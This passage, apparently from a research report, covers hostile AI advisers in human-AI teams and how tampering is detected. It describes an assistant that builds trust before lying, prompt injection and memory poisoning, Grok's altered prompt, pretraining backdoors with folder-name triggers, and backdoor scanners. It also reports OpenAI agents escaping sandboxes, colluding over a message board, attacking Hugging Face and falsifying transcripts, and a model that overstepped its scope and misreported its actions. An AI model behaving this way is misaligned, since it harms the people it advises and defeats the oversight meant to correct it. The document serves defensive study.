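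Kim and colleagues planned a larger experiment in which a pilot uses drones to search for injured soldiers. Malicious software changes a drone's route and may also falsify the display to hide the change. The plan has 12 scenarios, three for each combination of attack or no attack with alert or no alert. The pilot can repair the affected part, land the drone, call in another, or ignore the alert. For some options, Sentinel predicts how much of the system will work afterwards and how long the repair will take, with a margin of error. The scenarios vary ten factors, including battery power and distance from home. This design is an efficient way to find each factor's separate effect, but it can't cleanly isolate the combined effect of an attack and an alert, which was the main influence on suspicion in the ground-vehicle experiment.

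SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the project two years later. The researchers recruited pilots at the US Air Force Institute of Technology to test whether a pilot with Sentinel chooses better remedies than either would alone. The report's summary presents this as a hypothesis and gives no figures for it. It recommends that operators learn to stay appropriately suspicious even without an alert, and to reject a recommendation that doesn't suit the mission.

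None of these studies compared trained operators with untrained ones during the same attack, so the main evidence for training is still what went wrong without it. Training would also have to prepare operators for an attack on the detector. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, warns that an adversary could make Sentinel miss attacks, raise false alarms or reconfigure the vehicle wrongly. It argues that Sentinel should be much simpler than the system it protects, which would make it cheaper to secure. An operator who has learned to check the camera only after an alert would be easy to fool if an attacker stopped Sentinel from sending alerts.

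## An AI adviser that earns trust before it misleads

An attacker who controls a team's AI adviser can leave it honest until people rely on it, then use it to mislead them. The attacker might gain control through a backdoor planted during training or through instructions hidden in text the adviser reads. The drone operators could compare a map with a camera picture, but people who take advice often have little to go on except the adviser's record, which in this attack is mostly genuine.

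### How trust follows a record

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The model's prediction of a person's trust is the mean of that curve:

trust = α/(α + β).

Each success by the machine adds w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. The two weights show how strongly this person reacts to successes and failures.

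Suppose a person starts with α and β both at 1, so her trust is 0.5, and that both weights are 1. After 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones, her trust is 9/12, or 0.75. The adviser then starts misleading her and gets three of the next five answers wrong. Her trust falls to 11/17, or about 0.65. She still expects it to be right about 65% of the time, although it has been right only 40% of the time since it started misleading her.

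A longer honest record makes this worse because her trust falls more slowly. After 8 right answers and 2 wrong, 6 wrong answers in a row would lower her trust to 0.5, but after 80 right and 20 wrong, it would take 60. The table shows how the same five answers, three of them wrong, affect people who count the record differently.

| How the person counts | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
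| All answers equally, after 8 right and 2 wrong | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| All answers equally, after 80 right and 20 wrong | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Failures double, after 8 right and 2 wrong | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Only the last five answers, previously 4 right and 1 wrong | 0.71 | 0.43 |

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each supervised four simulated drones with an imperfect threat detector and reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. For most people, the detector's failures affected trust more than its successes did. The model didn't fit some people well. Those Guo and Yang call "oscillators" reported trust that swung widely, and a few "disbelievers" reported very low trust almost throughout.

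The model assumes that the machine's ability stays the same, which Guo and Yang list as a limitation. If it does, a person is right to count the whole record, because every answer is evidence about the same adviser. But if someone has subverted the adviser, its early answers are evidence only of how it performed before that.

### A trivia game with a hostile assistant

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, built an attacker that exploits this. In a laboratory, 25 teams of three university students each played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the players chose a difficulty level and answered the question alone. They then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question by chat, and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to those who answered correctly. The game then revealed the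 correct answer.

The assistant was right 75% of the time for the first 10 rounds, then worked against the team for the other 15 without the players knowing. Relying on it at first was sensible. The players seem to have answered about 63% of easy questions correctly, 42% of medium ones and 35% of hard ones, so the assistant was probably their best teammate in those first 10 rounds. They also gave it more points on harder questions.

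To simplify the calculation, Musaffar and colleagues had the hostile assistant answer correctly when all three players were right and wrongly when all three were wrong. It could choose whether to lie only when some players were right and others wrong. When it lied, it gave the same answer as the player with the best record so far, provided that player was wrong in that round, so the lie looked like agreement with a strong teammate.

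Suppose one player is right and two are wrong, and every player gives 40 points to the assistant and 20 to each person. If the assistant tells the truth, 60 of each player's 100 points go to a right answer, compared with only 20 if it lies. But a lie also reduces trust in the assistant. In the Beta example, a wrong answer after 8 right and 2 wrong lowers trust from 0.75 to 0.69, while a right answer would raise it to 0.77 and make the next lie more damaging. The attacker compares these effects over the rounds ahead. Near the end of the game, it has little future influence to protect, so it lies more often.

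Musaffar and colleagues compared two ways of predicting how players would respond. One attacker used a cognitive model that extended the Beta model to a team, with separate weights for trust in people and trust in the assistant. The other used a small neural network trained on game records, whose inputs included how often each teammate had been right in the last five rounds.

The 13 teams that faced the learned model scored significantly worse than in their first ten rounds (p < 0.01). The 12 teams that faced the cognitive model also scored lower on average, but that drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). With so few teams, this doesn't show that the cognitive model's attack was harmless. The cognitive model had predicted the players' division of points less accurately than a rule that gave everyone equal points, which may explain its weaker attack. The abstract of the version published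 at the ICLR machine-learning conference, *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), gives a more favorable account, placing the cognitive model's predictions not far behind those of the learned model.

The experiment lacked two comparisons. No team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant, so tiredness or a run of unfamiliar questions could account for part of the drop. There was also no team whose assistant made the same number of mistakes at random. The attackers acted in 260 of the 375 later rounds, so if every attack was a wrong answer, the assistant's accuracy fell from 75% to about 31%. An adviser that got this much worse would probably hurt a team that had come to rely on it, even if its mistakes were random. The experiment shows that people kept giving weight to a bad adviser, but not how much the timing of the attacks added to the harm.

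The teams came to distrust the assistant. Under the learned attacker, the points they put behind its answers fell steadily and significantly as the game went on. Musaffar and colleagues judge that this distrust came too late to prevent most of the harm. The players also failed to learn which of them was best at trivia. The assistant may have damaged the best player's standing along with its own by agreeing with that player when it gave deliberately false answers, or the players may have been too similar in skill to tell apart.

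In *When AI Persuades* (2026), an experiment with persuasive explanations for wrong AI answers, trust fell gradually as people repeatedly caught the AI misleading them, and runs of good answers restored it. A small group trusted AI more afterwards, when the misleading explanations had matched their expectations. An adviser can also influence people who don't trust it. *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* found that teams adopted an AI assistant's vocabulary even when they considered the assistant unhelpful, although this is much less serious than accepting its answers.

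The attack also worked on language models. Musaffar and colleagues gave several models, all now old, the records and chat logs and asked them to divide the points. The models scored close to the human teams, and every model did worse in the rounds with attacks, even though its instructions warned that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose. Scores fell most for the models that reason step by step before answering, mainly because they had scored highest before the attack.

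### How far the trivia game carries over

Everyone in the game learns the right answer after each round. The attacker needs this information to plan, and Musaffar and colleagues think the attack would be largely ineffective in the real world, where feedback is slow and often ambiguous. But slow feedback also makes the attack harder for the victims to notice. If a hospital learns only after 30 days whether its software was right, a doctor's trust hardly changes while the attack is under way. Musaffar and colleagues suggest the damage could be greater without immediate feedback. A crude attacker who waits six months and then lies about one important case doesn't need to know how anyone's trust is changing.

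An adviser that talks can also support one lie with others. Vaugrante and colleagues (2026), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks*, note that a model gives users few clues if its deception stays consistent across a conversation. They got mixed results when they tested whether models could stay consistent over several turns. The trivia assistant never wrote a message, so the players only had to judge its choices.

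### Language models as judges of the record

If people notice sabotage too late, a separate AI system might watch the team for them. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) gave language models stretches of the trivia records and asked whether the assistant was helping or sabotaging the team. The longer stretches were split evenly between honest and hostile rounds, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

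| Length of record | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | o3 | 82.0% correct |
| 10 rounds | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% correct |
| 10 rounds | GPT-4o | 51.2% correct, no better than guessing |
| 5 rounds | GPT-4.1-mini, after fine-tuning | 82.6% correct |
| 1 round | All models without fine-tuning | Flagged nothing |

The ten-round test used only 50 stretches, so its margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples from the task, made a large difference for short records. After fine-tuning on 50 examples, GPT-4.1-mini flagged all single-round attacks, but it also flagged about 18% of the harmless rounds. The researchers then called an assistant malicious only once the number of flagged rounds passed a threshold. The best threshold, three rounds, was about 78% accurate.

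The judges' accuracy is less impressive if they could see the correct answers, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they could. One passage and the prompt in the appendix include the correct answer in each round's data, but another passage describes the judge as working without it. If the judges had the answers, they could have counted the assistant's mistakes. An honest assistant gets about 2.5 answers in ten wrong, and the hostile one about 7. If mistakes were independent and occurred at those rates, a rule that labelled any assistant with five or more mistakes in ten answers as hostile would be right about 93% of the time, which is better than any of the language models.

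The single-round results also look like what a judge would get by simply flagging mistakes. In the 250 honest rounds, an assistant with 75% accuracy would give about 62 wrong answers, and 365 rounds in total had no attack. If every attack was a wrong answer, a rule that flagged all wrong answers would catch every attack and falsely flag about 17% of the rounds without one, which is almost exactly what the fine-tuned model did. These figures suggest that a simple rule can easily identify the attack, contrary to what Musaffar, Singh and Bullo maintain. But if the judges worked without the answers, 82% would be an achievement, because they would have had to infer sabotage from the pattern of choices and the players' chat.

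Without fine-tuning, the judges leaned towards calling the assistant helpful. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo compare this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. The prompt may have contributed, because it told the judges that people can be too quick to distrust a helpful AI. It also told them that the assistant would make more mistakes on harder questions, which let them excuse many of its lies as mistakes. When the researchers withheld the difficulty level and the division of points, every model except o3 improved.

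No attacker in the study tried to fool the judge. An attacker that knew about the judge could lie less often, or mostly on hard questions, to avoid detection. The researchers also didn't test what a team would do with the warnings. If only one assistant in 100 were hostile, and a judge correctly classified 82% of hostile assistants and 82% of honest ones, only about 4% of the assistants it flagged would be hostile. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo recommend such a judge as one safeguard among several, for instance to trigger a closer audit.

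### When the whole team gets the same bad advice

Adding people helps a team only if their mistakes are fairly independent, and an adviser they all consult can remove that independence. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, showed 17 people the view from a simulated drone in virtual reality. As each object came into range, an AI system marked it red if it classed it as a target and blue if it didn't. The participants knew the system made mistakes, and they had two and a half seconds to decide for themselves. In half the sessions, dim light made the objects harder to see.

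The participants worked alone, and Baker and colleagues later used a computer to group their answers into every possible team of two, four, six or eight. In dim light, a majority vote of eight people was right 99.0% of the time when the AI cue was right and 42.6% when it was wrong. Individuals averaged 43.5% under wrong cues. Voting improves on individual judgement when most members are more likely to be right than wrong. The wrong cues pushed average individual accuracy below 50%, so larger teams did slightly worse than small ones.

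It was reasonable for participants to follow the cue, since the reported accuracies imply that it was wrong only about one time in six, and the eight-person vote was still right 89% of the time overall. The AI system's errors also weren't timed strategically, so despite the paper's title, it was closer to an unreliable adviser than a scheming one. An attacker who could choose when the cue was wrong would save the errors for the most important targets.

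Baker and colleagues also recorded the participants' brain activity and trained a classifier for each person, hoping to detect what the person had seen before the wrong cue could affect the decision. Under wrong cues, teams that combined only these signals were right 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.4% for votes weighted by the participants' stated confidence. The best individual in each team averaged 82.6%, though a real team would have to know who that was.

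The brain-signal result is preliminary. The classifiers were most accurate where they were least confident, which is odd for a method that gives more weight to confident signals. The paper also suggests that the researchers scored each classifier partly on trials it had trained on, which would inflate its accuracy. The simulation produced more than 11 million team decisions, but they all came from the same 17 people, who never spoke to each other. The failure of the majority vote is easier to believe because that finding depends only on the participants' answers.

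### How predictability helps an attacker

The learned attacker worked because the teams were predictable. A small network with a five-round memory could estimate how much weight players would give each teammate. Crews need that same mutual predictability to coordinate. Publishing a machine's limits also helps attackers. An adversary who has read about the ground vehicle's drift under trees knows where a false position will look normal.

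Less predictable people would not be an improvement. Guo and Yang's disbelievers would lose little to a hostile adviser but also gain little from a good one, and nobody could make plans that rely on the oscillators.

Keeping a known limit secret is sometimes the right choice. As an invented example, suppose that in 1,000 trips through forest, operators who don't know about the drift take 100 wrong turns, and those who do take 10. Suppose also that publishing the limit raises the number of successful attacks from 1 to 10. Publication then prevents 90 wrong turns and adds 9 attacks, so secrecy is better only if an attack does more than ten times as much harm as a wrong turn. An attack on a supply vehicle might do about as much harm as a wrong turn, but an attack on an armed vehicle could easily do a hundred times as much.

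But secrets about limits are hard to keep. An adversary can buy the same vehicle and drive it under trees, and the learned attacker inferred the players' unpublished habits from records of play. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The comparison with teams is imperfect, because an army can change a key overnight but can't change a vehicle's weakness or a crew's habits as fast. Still, it suggests keeping secret only what is easy to change. Musaffar and colleagues made a similar judgement when they published the details of their attack, arguing that defenders would learn from it and that its limitations made misuse unlikely.

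A team can easily change when and where it checks. The ground vehicle can behave the same way every day while the operator compares its position with a landmark at unpredictable times. Bait tasks and watermarks work on this principle. A team with an AI adviser could check a random tenth of the adviser's answers against an independent source. Teammates don't need to know the schedule to work together, so hiding it doesn't hinder them. This method fails if the adviser can read the schedule, which is a real risk for an assistant with access to the team's files, or if nobody can look up the right answer in time.

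A team can also change how it weighs an adviser's past answers. If it considers only the last five, it notices much sooner when the adviser turns hostile. At the error rates in the trivia game, a hostile assistant would get at least three of five answers wrong about 82% of the time. An honest one would do so about 10% of the time, so the team would often suspect a sound adviser. Considering only recent answers also lets a hostile adviser regain trust with a few good ones. Counting failures more heavily creates another weakness, because an attacker may want the team to reject good advice. Musaffar and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues (2023) on attacks designed to reduce people's trust in an AI system, much as the false collision warnings reduced the airline pilots' trust.

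The most robust defence is to decide in advance that any decision whose stakes exceed a set threshold needs confirmation from a source the adviser can't influence, however good the adviser's record. An attacker gains little by knowing this rule, just as a missile officer gains little by knowing that a launch needs two keys. The attacker can still mislead the team about decisions below that threshold, so the rule only limits the damage, and the extra checks take time and money.

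The confirming source also has to be independent in practice. A colleague who has seen the same red mark on the same screen adds very little, as the drone votes showed. Having people write down their own answers before they see the adviser's did not prevent harm in the trivia game. Players did this in every round, and the learned attacker still lowered their scores. They knew what they had first thought, but they didn't know the right answer, and the assistant had usually been more accurate than they were until it began misleading them.

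## Recognising tampering in language models and agents

The hostile trivia assistant lied because researchers had built it to. Outside the laboratory, an attacker usually has to subvert a model that someone else built, and can do so in three ways. The first is prompt injection, which means planting text that the model will treat as an instruction. The second is to change the model's configuration, the standing instructions and tools that its operator gives it. The third is to alter the model itself, by poisoning its training data or editing its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Attackers often poison training data to create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears.

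| Route | What an operator would see | What behavioural tests can find | What takes an integrity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The agent leaves its task after reading a page, email or file | How often it obeys harmless instructions planted in test documents | Whether someone altered a stored file or the agent's saved memory |
| Configuration | Odd behaviour towards many users, starting at one moment | A shift in its answers to a fixed set of questions | Who changed which instruction or tool, and when |
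| Training data or weights | Nothing until the trigger appears | Backdoors whose trigger the testers happen to use | Whether these are the weights the developer released |

### Instructions hidden in the input

A language model receives its user's request and the web page it is summarising as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence on the page as if it were the user's instruction. An operator who logs everything the model reads can find the sentence there. Checking the weights or the configuration won't reveal the tampering, because neither has changed.

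*Hidden in Memory* (2026) examines a version that is harder to trace, in which a document causes an agent to save a false note in its long-term memory. The note can affect later sessions, when the document is no longer in the agent's context. A dated record of every change to the memory would let the operator trace the note back to the document.

One defence is to tell the model to treat text inside documents as untrusted data. In the study, this worked for only some models and was fragile against attackers who adapted to it. Detectors that read the model's internal activity looked more promising, and a detector built for one model worked to some extent on another. These detectors require access to the model's internals, which most customers of a commercial service don't have.

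### The change to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change violated its "internal policies and core values".

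The replies were public, so users could see within hours that something was wrong. xAI's own systems seem to have been worse at detecting the problem. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company promised a round-the-clock team to catch incidents that its automated systems missed, and extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, since whoever made this change had bypassed the existing review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that records the date of every change.

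The tampering was easy to notice because it was crude, affecting even answers to questions unrelated to South Africa. If the new instruction had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, users might have attributed the slant to training data or ordinary error.

When some users asked Grok what its instructions were, it gave an incriminating answer. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that such answers are poor evidence because chatbots often make things up. An operator has to read the file containing a bot's instructions to find out what they are. xAI did that but didn't disclose who had changed Grok's instructions or how.

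Outsiders can compare a bot's behaviour with its published prompt, but they can't confirm that the running bot uses that prompt. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. After the May change, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same modification was responsible. Once tampering has happened, it could explain any strange answer, and ruling it out requires a dated change log.

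### Backdoors that ordinary tests miss

An operator may notice nothing wrong with a poisoned model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, after adding poisoned documents that made up 0.1% of the total. These documents read like routine technical writing and presented it as established fact that a certain trigger calls for a certain command, which downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again.

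The researchers then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that operates a computer. They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any folder path containing the name "anthropic", which would occur on the computers of the AI company Anthropic without an attacker planting it.

With the folder trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 10.5% for the rare characters. A rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the higher figure if all the prompts were equally susceptible. Without a trigger, the poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of computer tasks, and did so in at most 0.06% of samples on another set. They also did as well as clean models on tests of general ability,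 averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size, so, as Hu and colleagues point out, such tests do not reveal the backdoor.

Larger models were more susceptible. With the folder trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Nobody has shown that the trend continues up to the size of commercial models, which are far larger.

Poisoning a model takes surprisingly little data. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare characters still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though this result comes from a single training run. For simpler behaviours, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs hardly grows with model size (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes an attack on fine-tuning in which the poisoned examples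 contain only the answer "Sure", so a filter that looks for harmful text would miss them.

Behavioural tests can still catch a careless attacker. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoored agents leaked stored user data when certain words appeared in a request. One-word triggers were set off accidentally by about 1% of 5,000 ordinary requests, and three-word triggers by 0.1% to 0.2%. Even with a three-word trigger, a tester who ran all 5,000 requests and inspected every action would see five to ten leaks.

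Testing an agent in a copy of its real workplace makes a backdoor more likely to be found. At 8% per attempt, 40 trial tasks in folders with the company's own names would expose the folder backdoor about 96% of the time. The same tasks in a generic test environment would probably never trigger it. Neither test would expose a backdoor triggered by a phrase that the attacker is saving for one occasion.

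### Scanning the weights

Some defenders search the model itself for signs of a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three such signs. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner first prompts the model with the markers that normally open a chat turn and collects the fragments of training text it outputs. The scanner then tests pieces of these fragments as possible triggers. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output much less varied, because the backdoor steers the model towards one fixed response. Incomplete versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover it exactly.

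*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of a set of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. However, 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. A company that screens thousands of downloaded models needs a rate far below 20%.

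Microsoft also says that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only as an online service, and that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Hu and colleagues' download command is a fixed response, but they spread their poison thinly through web text, whereas Microsoft planted its test backdoors by fine-tuning. A model might leak thinly spread poison less readily.

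Other methods monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers, built without knowledge of the trigger, that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave with a discrimination score above 99%. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using a harmless backdoor that switched the output from English to French or German. Such a monitor can stop a bad action, but only once the trigger has appeared. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can be used before then. On a model whose trigger was a tag containing the word "deployment", the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but an analyst would know from them where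 to look.

Researchers planted the backdoors in the models used in these tests. An attacker who has read the papers would try to avoid the known signs, so the detection rates are probably higher than they would be against a real attacker.

### What integrity checks can settle

Integrity checks test whether a component is the one it should be, regardless of how it behaves. The basic tool for checking a model's weights is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole file. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash. If the developer signs the hash with a secret key, anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file is the one the developer released. This detects a swap or an edit made after release. It can't detect Hu and colleagues' backdoor, because the developer would unknowingly sign the poisoned weights. To catch that kind of tampering, the developer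 needs records of where the training data came from.

Version pinning means asking a supplier for one fixed version of a model, so that ordinary updates don't change its behaviour unannounced. A change log helps keep changes to instructions and tools from going unnoticed, provided that people who can make those changes can't also edit the log.

A customer who reaches a model over the internet can't compute a hash of its weights, but can compare its answers with those of a reference copy. Suppose the reference copy refuses a share p of some test questions and the served model refuses a share q. To have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the customer has to put about

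n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

questions to each. If the rates are 10% and 15%, n is about 680. If they are 10% and 11%, it is nearly 15,000. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a more sensitive comparison of whole answers on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave measurably different answers from Meta's own weights. Suppliers often compress models to save money, so a difference is a reason to ask questions and doesn't prove tampering. Like bait tasks, the questions also miss a backdoor unless one of them contains its trigger.

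Since none of these checks is complete, Hu and colleagues think watching what the agent does is the more practical defence. Whatever the trigger, the agent eventually has to run the command, so a guard that allows only approved commands, or asks a person to confirm risky ones, can block it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents behaved as operators would expect a compromised teammate to, although no outsider had tampered with them. OpenAI was using a test named ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet access, but the agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal store.

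OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents left each other messages in the store and, from July 8, used flaws in it to reach the internet. They found login credentials there for users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems and gained administrator-level access to some of them.

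METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for solutions. The motive is less certain than the scale of the attack because METR's investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they called often unreliable.

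| Date | Who noticed what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Those in charge of incident response still hadn't grasped the board's significance in early July |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed a crash of the package store | OpenAI blocked the known flaws and resumed testing on July 7 |
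| By July 16 | Hugging Face detected an intruder | It disclosed the attack |
| July 19–20 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity at OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the test and connected the two cases |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew of it. According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face used language models to sort its security records and reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 logged events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly identified the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company couldn't tell which model was behind the attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI's staff made the connection from records when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because they had been stolen.

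Integrity checks would have found nothing wrong with the agents, because their weights were what OpenAI's training had produced. OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to that training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles by forbidden means. The behaviour was therefore closer to an unknown limit than to tampering, though some OpenAI staff knew about part of it by late June. The message board also worked somewhat like prompt injection. OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the things that drew agents away from their tasks.

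The agents replaced a trusted component in the package store with their own software under the same name. OpenAI found no sign that any other system ran it, but a system that checked only the name would have run it. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors relied on. The record of an agent's actions is safest somewhere the agent can't write to.

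### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, shortly before it was due in October, after finding problems in internal tests. The model was meant to handle complex work with little supervision, so users would expect it to stay within the task they had authorised and to report accurately what it had done. In the tests, it sometimes carried on without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

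The testers could tell that the new model had got worse because they had its predecessor as a baseline, but they didn't yet know why. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI finds it hard to encourage this persistence while keeping a model within its permitted scope. The company plans to investigate the cause.

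Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorised attacks through other people's software in 29.2% of runs when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulated cybersecurity tasks. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. In some tests, GPT-6 Astra did so after being told that anything not listed was out of scope. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

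Monitoring of agents during training seems to have improved since July. On September 20, another OpenAI model got past its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. A monitor flagged this after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

### Why surprise can't identify tampering

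Anyone who judged these cases by behaviour alone would probably have got most of them wrong. Grok's replies looked like a malfunction but came from tampering. The intrusion at Hugging Face looked like the work of a criminal gang but came from a test OpenAI had set up badly. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents looked normal but would run an attacker's commands.

Surprising behaviour is strong evidence of tampering only if the system rarely surprises people for other reasons, and language models often make irregular errors. An operator who sees an agent overstep therefore also has to check what the agent read, whether its instructions, tools or version changed, whether its weights match a signed copy, and whether other copies behave the same way. If these checks find nothing, the developer's training records may show the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent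 root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers should examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

How hard tampering is to detect also depends on the operating envelope. Suppose an attacker alters an agent so that it oversteps its authority in an extra 2% of runs. If a sound copy never oversteps, a single case is enough to start an inquiry, and there is an 80% chance of seeing at least one in 80 runs. If a sound copy already oversteps in 6.3% of runs, the formula for comparing two models gives about 2,600 runs of each for the same chance of detecting the change. At 29.2%, it gives about 8,300. The two higher rates are the institute's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, used here only as examples.

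Those calculations assume that everyone agrees on what counts as overstepping. If an agent's instructions are only to "use whatever tools are needed", an unexpected connection to an outside server breaks no rule, so nobody counts it and the attacker doesn't need to hide it. If the instructions list the servers the agent may contact, the same connection is a clear violation that a simple program can detect. The list won't stop an attacker who can do harm through an approved server, and someone has to update it as the work changes.
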